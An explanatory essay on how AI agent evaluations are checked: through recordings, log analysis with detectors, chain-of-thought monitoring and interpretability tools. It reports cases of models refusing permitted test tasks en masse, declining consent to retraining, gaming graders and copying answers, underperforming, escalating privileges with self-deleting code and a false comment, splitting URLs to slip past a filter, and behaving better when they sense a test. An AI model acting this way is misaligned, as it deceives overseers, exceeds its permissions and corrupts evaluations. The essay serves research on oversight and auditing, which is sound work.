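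With the instructions, the best judge, GPT-5.5, achieved 80.9% balanced accuracy on the harder part of the benchmark. It rejected 90.0% of the bad runs but accepted only 71.8% of the good ones. At those rates, it would catch 45 of the 50 bad runs among the 1,000 in the earlier example and wrongly fail about 268 good ones. Ordinary runs should be easier to judge, because the harder part consists of runs that three other models often misjudged. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 scored 92.6%. Across the benchmark, judges were worst at identifying harmful side effects, such as a message posted to the wrong channel after the requested work was done.

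Better design can make judges much more accurate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that two earlier judges passed at least 45% and 22% of bad runs. A new judge passed almost none, and it agreed with humans as often as humans agreed with each other. Giving the earlier judges the same underlying model as the new one improved them only modestly.

Another approach is to let the judge look beyond the recording. In tests for *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge model passed 15% to 28% of bad runs, depending on the software. A system that explored the software itself passed 5% to 14%. It left 18% to 30% of runs undecided, and counting those as failures helps keep its false positives low.

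### What the agent would have done

Exploring the software can settle what the agent did, but not what it would have done in a different situation. DeepMind's agent without vision was fairly good at answering questions about the room. Abramson and colleagues presume that it guessed, using answers common in its training data. In a video of one correct answer, it would look just like an agent that had examined the room, though it might well have given the same answer if the room had been different. In other scenarios, it failed almost every instruction to do something, which made its blindness obvious.

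The StarCraft players ran into the same limit. Of the 202 questions they asked each other, 16 were about what a player could have done or would do next, and 7 were about why a player had not done something. One participant wondered why a large army was standing in a corner instead of attacking. The replay showed that the army stayed there, but not whether it would have moved if the enemy had been weaker.

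To find out what a recording misses, someone has to intervene. Milani and colleagues suggest changing the camera's viewpoint or deliberately blocking an agent's path. They still recommend starting with videos, because taking part can make people worse judges. In earlier studies where people judged opponents during a game, some concentrated on playing and others on judging, and the results were unreliable.

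The Standardised Test Suite lets researchers intervene to a limited extent by returning an agent to the same moment ten times, so they can see whether a success was typical or lucky. But this requires restoring the world exactly as it was, which Abramson and colleagues think is probably impractical outside a simulation. And because the other player does nothing after the agent takes over, the suite can't show how the agent would handle an objection or a change of mind. To find out, an evaluator has to run the agent again with a partner who responds, which a screen recording doesn't let them do.

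## The case for reading the full log

A log contains the agent's exact commands and written reasoning, which a screen recording usually lacks. Logs are also text, so a program can search thousands of them for a phrase. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on nine anonymised models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In every task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and enter it through a submission tool. The newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

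The researchers then analysed the 6,390 logs. Around 30% of those from one model, B4, were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically typed this into the submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These runs counted as failures, but B4 hadn't tried to solve the tasks, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't say whether it was able to. This matters in a safety test because a model that refuses one request may comply with a differently worded one.

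Three other models tried for a while and then gave up, making fewer tool calls and writing long messages about why a task was impossible. Two more hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. One of them was a top scorer, and its 55% score may understate what it can do.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that only logs show how and why an agent achieved its results. For example, some of the web agents that copied a test's answers first wrote in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems". Reasoning can also reveal intentions that an agent failed to carry out. METR found that OpenAI's o3 had looked for a leaked solution in a task's metadata without finding one.

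### How to analyse thousands of logs

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure based on practice at the AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and elsewhere. Their running example is a cybersecurity test on which a model scored unexpectedly low. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. **Choose what the analysis must establish.** It might be whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to ordinary use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust the low score.
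2. **Collect the inputs, actions, outputs and grading.** An analyst can't decide whether a shortcut was cheating without the exact instructions. Tool outputs matter too. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave away that it was a test. Researchers discovered this only later.
3. **Read some logs.** The sample should include passes, failures and oddities, such as suspiciously short successes. In the example, some agents called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
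4. **Write a detector.** This is a program, or a model with written instructions, that labels each log. The first version searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it missed refusals in other words. The second was a model that sorted logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of labelling the log.
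5. **Check the detector by hand.** A person labels a sample, including logs that the detector did not flag, and compares the two sets of labels. In the example they matched 99.0% of the time.
6. **Estimate how often the behaviour occurs.** Analysts should do this separately for passes and failures. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, cheating has not inflated the score much.

The 99.0% comes from an easy case, since most refusals are obvious, and a single researcher supplied the labels. During the check, the team noticed that some models gave up by claiming that a task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the detector on the same sample. A detector adjusted to fit one sample will tend to score better on it than on other logs, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the detector on logs that were not used to refine it.

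Correlations in the final counts may not be causal. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that took steps to verify their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Verification may help, but a run that is already going well also gives the agent more to verify. Separating these explanations would require running the same agents with and without an instruction to check their work.

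### Finding one disaster and estimating a rate

The accuracy a detector needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and delete a customer's database in ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of the deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs will flag nine deletions and about 100 harmless runs. Somebody can read all the flagged logs and confirm the nine deletions. A single confirmed deletion proves that the agent can do this, and the false alarms only add reading time. For this kind of search, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the detector to miss as few cases as possible.

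False alarms distort an estimate of the rate, as they did for raters with 90% balanced accuracy, but far more when the behaviour is this rare. The detector flags 1.09% of runs, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But if the hand check had put the false-alarm rate at 0.5% instead of 1%, the estimate would have been 0.66%. If agents refused in 30% of runs, the same error would only change the estimate to 30.4%. So an analyst can estimate the rate of common behaviour from a detector's labels and a careful hand check, but for rare behaviour it is safer to read every flagged log.

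It is harder to show that a disaster never happened. If someone reads 300 randomly chosen logs that the detector passed and finds no deletions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed logs contain one. The detector could still have missed almost 100 deletions. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when real ones are scarce. An evaluator could add invented logs with known deletions to the collection and count how many the detector finds.

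### What the logs of an airline test revealed

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the airline half of τ-bench, the customer-service test that compares databases. They measured pass^5, the five-attempt version of pass^k, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task passes all five attempts only about 59% of the time.

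They first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, and for tasks on which more capable models failed more often than weaker ones. The second pattern is a good clue to a faulty test, since a better model is more likely to follow the written policy and so to disagree with a wrong answer key. Two AI judges then read the logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the expected answer, and decided whether the agent or the test was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

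- In nine tasks, the expected answer broke the airline's own policy, for example by cancelling a booking that did not qualify.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous or the customer departed from them. One customer confused the direction of a flight.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading contained an error, such as a mismatched customer name.

Average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the original score was just over half the corrected one. The average agent could reliably solve about ten tasks, nearly all of them among the sound 25. Agents might not reliably solve 40% of the faulty tasks even if someone repaired them, because those tasks may be harder for other reasons.

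The faults seem real, because 20 of the 25 tasks were among the 24 that researchers at Amazon had separately flagged. The AI judges found almost all of the 25 but also flagged sound tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 and 12 sound tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 and 9 sound tasks. Without the hand check, removing every task GPT-5 flagged would have cut the test by 70%.

Reading the logs also exposed a weakness that the score had hidden. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A database comparison fails these runs just as it fails a run in which the agent misreads a date, so the score can't separate the two. An airline would care about the difference,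 because customers who learn that an agent gives in to pressure will try it again. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely, but it is large enough to justify a proper test.

Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs and found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that a ready-made agent in τ-bench's official code had real test tasks among its worked examples, so they had to discard the results of runs they had already paid for.

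### Does reading the reasoning catch more?

Researchers test what written reasoning adds by giving the same runs to three monitors, usually AI judges. One sees only the agent's actions, another sees only its reasoning, and the third sees everything. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) call the improvement over the actions-only monitor "uplift". They argue that effort to keep models' reasoning readable is justified only if there is uplift.

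OpenAI has done much of the work on measuring monitorability, which *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour, in this case from its reasoning. The reasoning does not have to be complete. If a model omits 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication, its reasoning is still easy to follow because the monitor can fill in that step. OpenAI already monitors reasoning to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour by agents it uses internally.

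Newer studies also find that seeing the reasoning helps monitors. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors that saw only actions did much worse than those that saw the reasoning or everything. Looped models repeat part of their internal processing before producing each word. In some tests, the prompt contained a cue towards a particular answer. The reasoning explicitly connected the answer to the cue, but the final answer sometimes omitted this connection, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The "action" here was only a short written answer from a small model (1.4 billion parameters). An agent that issues hundreds of commands gives an action-only monitor more evidence.

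*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that use tools while secretly pursuing a side task. Access to an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent revealed the side task there but not in its tool calls. The researchers still rely mainly on actions, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

The benefit of reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions probably depends on the kind of misbehaviour. An agent has to issue a command to delete a database, so the log of its actions is enough. Deliberately failing a test can look just like honest failure unless the agent writes about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to reasoning, but Davies and Bearman point out that the companies use different tasks and measures, which makes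 it hard to compare the benefit across their models.

Even within one company the measurement can go wrong. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers run a model 30 times on a problem with something added to change its behaviour and 30 times without it. The effect is

share of runs showing the behaviour with the addition − share showing it without

A monitor should then detect the behaviour that the addition caused. Guan and colleagues used to keep every problem where the measured effect was positive. But when an addition does nothing, about half of the measured effects are positive by chance, so the monitor was penalised for failing to detect something that did not happen. In a test of deliberate underperformance, this made monitorability appear to fall as training went on. They now use 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the other 40% to score the monitor, so a chance result in the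 first group doesn't carry over into the score.

Reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. However, the evidence that the model can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Models can also leave incriminating material out of their reasoning without being told to. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor flagged only 18% of reward-hacking runs on average.

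### When a detector follows its rule and still misleads

One objection to automated log reading is that somebody then has to evaluate the detector too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. But choosing a rule that captures the behaviour can be difficult even when the task is simple.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time, without telling them it was unreliable. One detector labelled a run "verified" if the agent repeated an earlier calculation. Another tracked whether a wrong number affected later steps.

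In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake, and reached the right answer. The detectors correctly recorded that the error had not spread and that the agent had not repeated the calculation. But someone who read "not verified" would conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator, when it had rejected the calculator's result. Depending on the model, silent corrections like this made up 10% to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell which number the agent used. These shares are approximate because the detector that counted the corrections made mistakes.

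The verification detector also made the opposite mistake, counting repeated calculations as checking when an agent was stuck in a loop. It labelled 16 of 81 reviewed runs "verified", but the human reviewer accepted only four of these and found two more that it had missed. The detector and the reviewer agreed on 67 runs (83%), fewer than the 75 on which a detector that never labelled anything "verified" would have agreed with the reviewer.

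Cohen's kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here it was 0.29. When two other people labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the detector's labels, their kappa with each other was also 0.29. A better detector wouldn't solve that problem, because people first need to agree on what counts as verification.

These detectors follow fixed rules that the researchers wrote for their own experiments, and a model reading the whole log might have recognised the silent corrections. Other problems in the audit would affect any detector:

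- **The software can fail in the agent's name.** On a chemistry task with a working calculator, gpt-oss-20b appeared to score 52%. In many runs, the service hosting the model had returned its tool requests as plain text, so the tools never ran. The model scored 97% on the runs that the service handled correctly.
- **Struggling agents meet more faults.** Each calculator call had the same chance of going wrong, so agents that made more calls met more errors. For one model that often got stuck in loops, runs with a fault scored about 26 points lower than runs without one. When the researchers compared runs only by whether the first call was faulty, the gap shrank to 8.4 points.
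- **Behaviour on one task may not carry over.** Three models repeated between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations in arithmetic. None repeated any in chemistry, where the numbers were too awkward for a model to notice that a result looked wrong.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with its evidence, and stating whether the detector's check applied to that run and whether something cut the run short. A reader could then see that "not verified" means only that the agent did not repeat a calculation.

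### Cost, privacy and missing parts of the log

Computing cost is a weaker objection to reading full logs than it seems. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, whose model calls came to 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At the price they list for GPT-5, having a judge model read all of those tokens once would cost about $3,100, plus the cost of its answers. Refining a detector takes several passes, but analysts can do most of them on a small sample.

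Human checking takes more time. Dubois and colleagues aimed to label a quarter of their logs by hand and found it hard to decide how many were enough. Checking a quarter of Kapoor and colleagues' logs would take roughly 700 to 1,100 hours at the pace of the industrial-workflow study. A few hundred logs would be enough to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs, but not to rule out a rare one.

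Logs can also contain customers' details, trade secrets and test answers that future agents might find if the logs are public. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing personal details and letting only independent evaluators see sensitive logs. But removing details can destroy evidence. In one of the faulty airline tasks, the customer's name did not match the records, and nobody could have spotted that in a log with the names blanked out. Replacing each name with a consistent false one would preserve the mismatch.

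Written reasoning is often missing. Some of the models in the calculator study did not return theirs, so Adeniji and colleagues could not tell whether those models had noticed an error without mentioning it in their visible text. Davies and Bearman note two reasons for developers to withhold reasoning. Rivals could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers gave METR access to raw reasoning under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman want such access for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders, which would not include a shop that only uses an agent to answer its customers.

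## The case for looking inside the model

Even a complete log may not show why an agent did something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run by an early version of the model. Its instructions barred it from reading the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It then submitted the answer without saying where it came from.

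Evaluators couldn't tell from the query alone whether the model was looking for the answer, since a careless agent and a cheating one might type the same thing. Anthropic examined the model's internals and found nothing of concern at the moment it wrote the query. After the answer appeared, activity that Anthropic links to cheating and to having privileged information became strong. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident and began cheating afterwards. The difference matters to developers because tighter database permissions would prevent the accident but wouldn't teach the model to admit that it had seen the answer.

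An agent's own explanation can be a poor substitute for evidence from inside the model. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other experiments have found that a model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer.

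### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes each token of text through a long series of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for that token, called activations. Later layers work from these numbers, so anything in the text that influences the model's next word has to pass through the activations somewhere, though finding it is difficult.

A **linear probe** tests the activations for one concept. A simple way to build a probe for "this is a test" is as follows:

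1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. In one of Anthropic's pairs, an AI is either undergoing a test through a simulated conversation or just having a conversation.
2. Run the model on these texts and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract the second average from the first. This gives one weight for each number in the list.
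4. For a new text, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.
5. Compare this score with the scores of ordinary runs to decide what counts as high.

For activations x and weights w, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the list had only three numbers, with weights of 1, 3 and −2, a text with activations of 2, 0 and −1 would score 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. A text with activations of 0, −1 and 1 would score 0 − 3 − 2 = −5, so the first text would look much more like a test.

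This arithmetic takes little compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that probes ran on every transcript for most of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** can turn up concepts that nobody listed in advance. It is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding together patterns from a large stock:

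x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each pattern d is called a feature, and f is how active that feature is at a given token. Training the autoencoder means reducing two penalties, one for differences between the rebuilt list and the original, and one for the total activity of the features. The second penalty favors using only a few features at a time, which is what "sparse" means. Without it, the autoencoder could use a little of every feature, and no single feature would mean much.

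The features come without names, so researchers label them by looking at the texts in which each is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to write. If a feature's texts are all about people hiding evidence, researchers might call it "concealment". The autoencoder for Mythos Preview worked on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

Anthropic also uses an activation verbaliser, a model trained to turn the activations at one token into a short English description. The descriptions are easy to read, but the verbaliser can make up details. Anthropic treats the descriptions as solid evidence of a concept if it keeps coming up, especially across several tokens.

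### Steering

Suppose a feature is active whenever an agent breaks a rule. It might cause the rule-breaking, or it might only respond to it, as a smoke alarm responds to a fire. Researchers can find out by steering, which means changing the activity themselves. While the model runs, they add some amount a of the feature's pattern to the activations:

new x = x + a·d

A positive value of *a* strengthens the feature and a negative value weakens it. The prompt stays the same, so a consistent change in behaviour must come from what the researchers added. But any disturbance of that size might have the same effect, so they also try unrelated patterns as a control. Anthropic made one from the difference between the patterns for a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

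One experiment began with a run in which Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed before, the model searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model searched less and tried to do the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

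Someone who had only observed the feature's activity would probably have expected stronger activity to mean more risky behaviour. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is bad. A small increase in activity can introduce the idea of the action, while a large increase triggers a refusal.

Anthropic also tested steering on real coding sessions. It cut the sessions off just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from there many times. Surprisingly, adding activity for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding activity for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, positive-emotion activity was also higher before destructive actions than before moments when the model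 stopped to think. These tests used an earlier version of the model, in which destructive actions were more common.

### What internals added when agents broke rules

To find misconduct during training, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged transcripts in which one of these features was more active than in about 99% of a reference set, had Claude sort them, and then read the most worrying ones. The results are individual cases, so they don't show how often models break rules.

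In one case outside training, an early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with higher privileges by putting it into a configuration file, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the innocent explanation that the removal would keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the clean-up commands, a feature for strategic manipulation was active, and the verbaliser produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version.

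A careful reader of the log would have caught much of this, because the model described its plan as "sneaky". In the run with the leaked answer, it also came close to confessing when it wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In both runs, the model's internals were most useful for testing innocent explanations, such as the tidy file comparisons or the accidental search.

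The same is true of a run by Mythos 5 that Anthropic describes. The instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The verbaliser described a trick to get past the filter, but a programmer could have worked out the purpose of the fragments from the log.

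Internals add more when the log contains no reason for the model's behaviour. In another run, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of research exhaustively. The model made a single tool call, said there were no relevant papers and stopped. The verbaliser's descriptions of that final message mention running out of tokens, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million left. From the log alone, a developer might have blamed laziness or a bad search tool. The internals suggest that the model misjudged its token budget, which the developer could check by changing the counter and running the task again.

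### Whether a model recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and evaluators can count those remarks in the logs. Examining a model's internals can reveal suspicions that it never writes down.

Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in its automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model invents situations to tempt it into misbehaving. The researchers removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbaliser at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns. They found no sign of test awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear awareness in 7.6%. According to a summary called *Evaluation Awareness*, the clear awareness appeared only in the model's internals in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8% and in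 both places in 0.3%. On these figures, someone who read only the text would have missed most of the clear cases.

The rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. Unspoken awareness appeared at least once in 28.7% of separate conversations and in most full investigations, which contain several conversations. The rate for investigations may be partly due to later conversations in which the auditor talked openly about the test.

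For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for coding. The verbaliser indicated test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. This suggests that false alarms are rare in routine coding. They could be more common in real situations involving shutdown or nuclear material, because the model might represent even a real emergency as artificial.

Anthropic then steered an early version of the model away from test awareness. It became moderately more willing to misbehave, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. If the steering worked as intended, test awareness had made the audit results look somewhat better than they should have, but the model didn't behave completely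 differently without it.

The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic measured test awareness with probes, with the verbaliser and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All of these measures were higher for more suspicious scenarios, so they probably detect something real, but they agreed only weakly with one another. When the researchers built audits from real coding sessions, the probe scores were similar to those for real use, while the other two measures were clearly higher. A developer's view of how realistic these audits were would therefore depend on which measure they used.

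The steering results were also less clear. Anthropic tried three patterns related to test awareness on 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model had often mentioned testing in them. Only one pattern, based on descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched, clearly reduced the model's remarks about testing and increased misbehaviour. Some unrelated control patterns changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may have come from the disturbance itself. In the runs that changed most, the model often identified a problem in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to help it notice them.

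The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, uses a different measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internals connect test awareness to a specific choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These are shares of whole transcripts, so they can't be compared with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview. cheema objects that the card has little or nothing on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The judge connects awareness to a choice by reading descriptions of the internals, which doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently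 without that awareness.

An outsider can test part of this without access to the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that used a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, with one added line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative and picked this line because it seemed the most revealing. The experiment shows what Fable 5.2 did when told about a test, but not how often it concludes by itself that it is being tested. Examining the model's internals is a better way to find that out.

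### Whether a model expects to be graded

During training, models may also come to expect a grader. In one run, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used them anyway and put a line with no function, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbaliser described the line as a signal to potential checkers. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden expectation affected the model's actions.

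For Mythos 5, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model expected a grader in coding tasks used for training. It took 50 random tokens of the model's text from each episode, ran the verbaliser on them and had an AI judge look for signs of this expectation. A second judge, with more context, then decided whether the awareness was unspoken, and whether the model merely expected a grader or was adapting its actions to please one. The judge found such adaptation almost only in environments where Anthropic saw a high risk of models exploiting AI graders.

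Anthropic presents the rates in charts. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, puts them at about 24% of training episodes in the high-risk coding environments, with 6% "actively exploitative". These figures are second-hand and don't cover ordinary use or all of the training. The analysis also used a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using the model.

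A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the verbaliser. This could be because the model mostly left its awareness of the grader unstated, or because the verbaliser described awareness that wasn't there. As a partial check, probes scored higher within the high-risk environments on the episodes that the verbaliser's descriptions had marked as grader-aware.

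The researchers also steered the model away from grader awareness. It then wrote fewer passages that presented small decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct or announced that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell, which suggests that graders had been rewarding these habits. The code itself seemed to change little, although Anthropic did not measure that. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced the habits but lowered grader awareness only modestly, so that awareness can't be their only cause.

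### What a label can support

A feature's label is someone's interpretation and can easily suggest too much. In one training run, a user asked Mythos Preview for a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, the model had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at the time, and anyone who saw only that label would imagine something much worse. For Mythos 5, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged an agent that was copying a reference solution from a project's history. During a long session of code optimisation, the verbaliser produced the phrase "visual fatigue", which describes a tired programmer better than a model.

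Supporters of these methods can reply that researchers don't have to take a label on trust, because they can test it on new texts, compare it with another tool or steer the feature. The boredom probe also led researchers to a real case of reward hacking, so a badly named probe can still be useful. These checks work less well for concepts the tools fail to detect. Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, although probes and the verbaliser both detected it. A missing feature therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoders had not learned the right features or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

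Activity can also reflect the topic of a text. A deception feature may be active simply because the model is reading a crime novel, and Anthropic discards groups of transcripts in which a model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Sometimes it is harder to tell whether the topic explains the activity. In an audit of Mythos 5, the conversation turned to retraining that the model might not want. The model calmly declined to consent and promised not to sabotage anything, while the verbaliser produced the phrase "weighing sabotage". Anthropic cautions that the subject of the conversation may explain the phrase.

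The evidence is stronger when the text doesn't mention the concept. In one coding session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active while it wrote this plan, although the plan mentioned neither.

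Even so, this case doesn't establish bad intent. The verbaliser's descriptions suggest that the model treated the workaround as legitimate because the user would make the final decision. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting round a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

An evaluator often doesn't need to establish intent. If certain activity inside the model tends to precede dangerous commands, it can prompt someone to review the run and judge the agent's conduct, just as a log detector does. A developer who wants to claim that a model deliberately deceived its users needs stronger evidence, ideally a steering experiment that changes the deception. The monitor that flags this activity also has to stay independent of training. Anthropic never used features or probe scores directly as a reward. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid detection.

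### Who can look, and what else they need

Nearly all the findings above come from a company examining its own models. Probes, autoencoders and steering require access to the network while it runs, which customers who rent a closed model don't have. The shop with the kettle refund could record its agent's screen and commands but could not build a probe for the identity-check rule. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem. For closed models, developers could give independent evaluators access under agreed terms, as several did when they gave METR access to written reasoning.

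A 2025 experiment shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when this didn't serve the user. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began exploiting flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights (the numbers that define the network) and its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

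This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed. As well as using sparse autoencoders, the successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The invented documents described the reward models' flaws in plain language, so a team could have learned a lot from a text search alone. To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, researchers would need at least two teams with only the weights and at least two with only the data.

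Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview provides a less artificial comparison. Some bad habits, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during post-training, and Anthropic tried to find out why. It struggled to trace the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases it worked better to simply search the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad runs. The researchers found examples in which training had rewarded very similar behaviour.

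## Does the record contain the evidence?

The payments ledger was the only record of the kettle agent's run that showed the second refund. A rater who can't open the ledger has to guess whether anything went wrong out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically how such guesses affect scores and what happens to an agent that learns from those scores.

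### Scoring what the rater believes

The theory treats a run as a sequence of world states, s. The sequence has a true value, G(s), which covers everything the rater cares about. The rater doesn't see s itself, only the observations it produces, O(s), such as the lines of a log. Several sequences can produce the same observations, so the rater forms a belief, B, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have happened. The rater's score for the run is the average value under that belief:

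G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum covers every possible s′. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the rater thinks a run with a clean record has a 90% chance of having succeeded, that run scores 0.9.

J is an agent's average true value over all its runs, and J_obs is its average score from the rater over the same runs. Ordinary RLHF treats raters' scores as true values, on the assumption that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues show that, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF would train an agent to maximise J_obs rather than J.

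### Two agents and one rater

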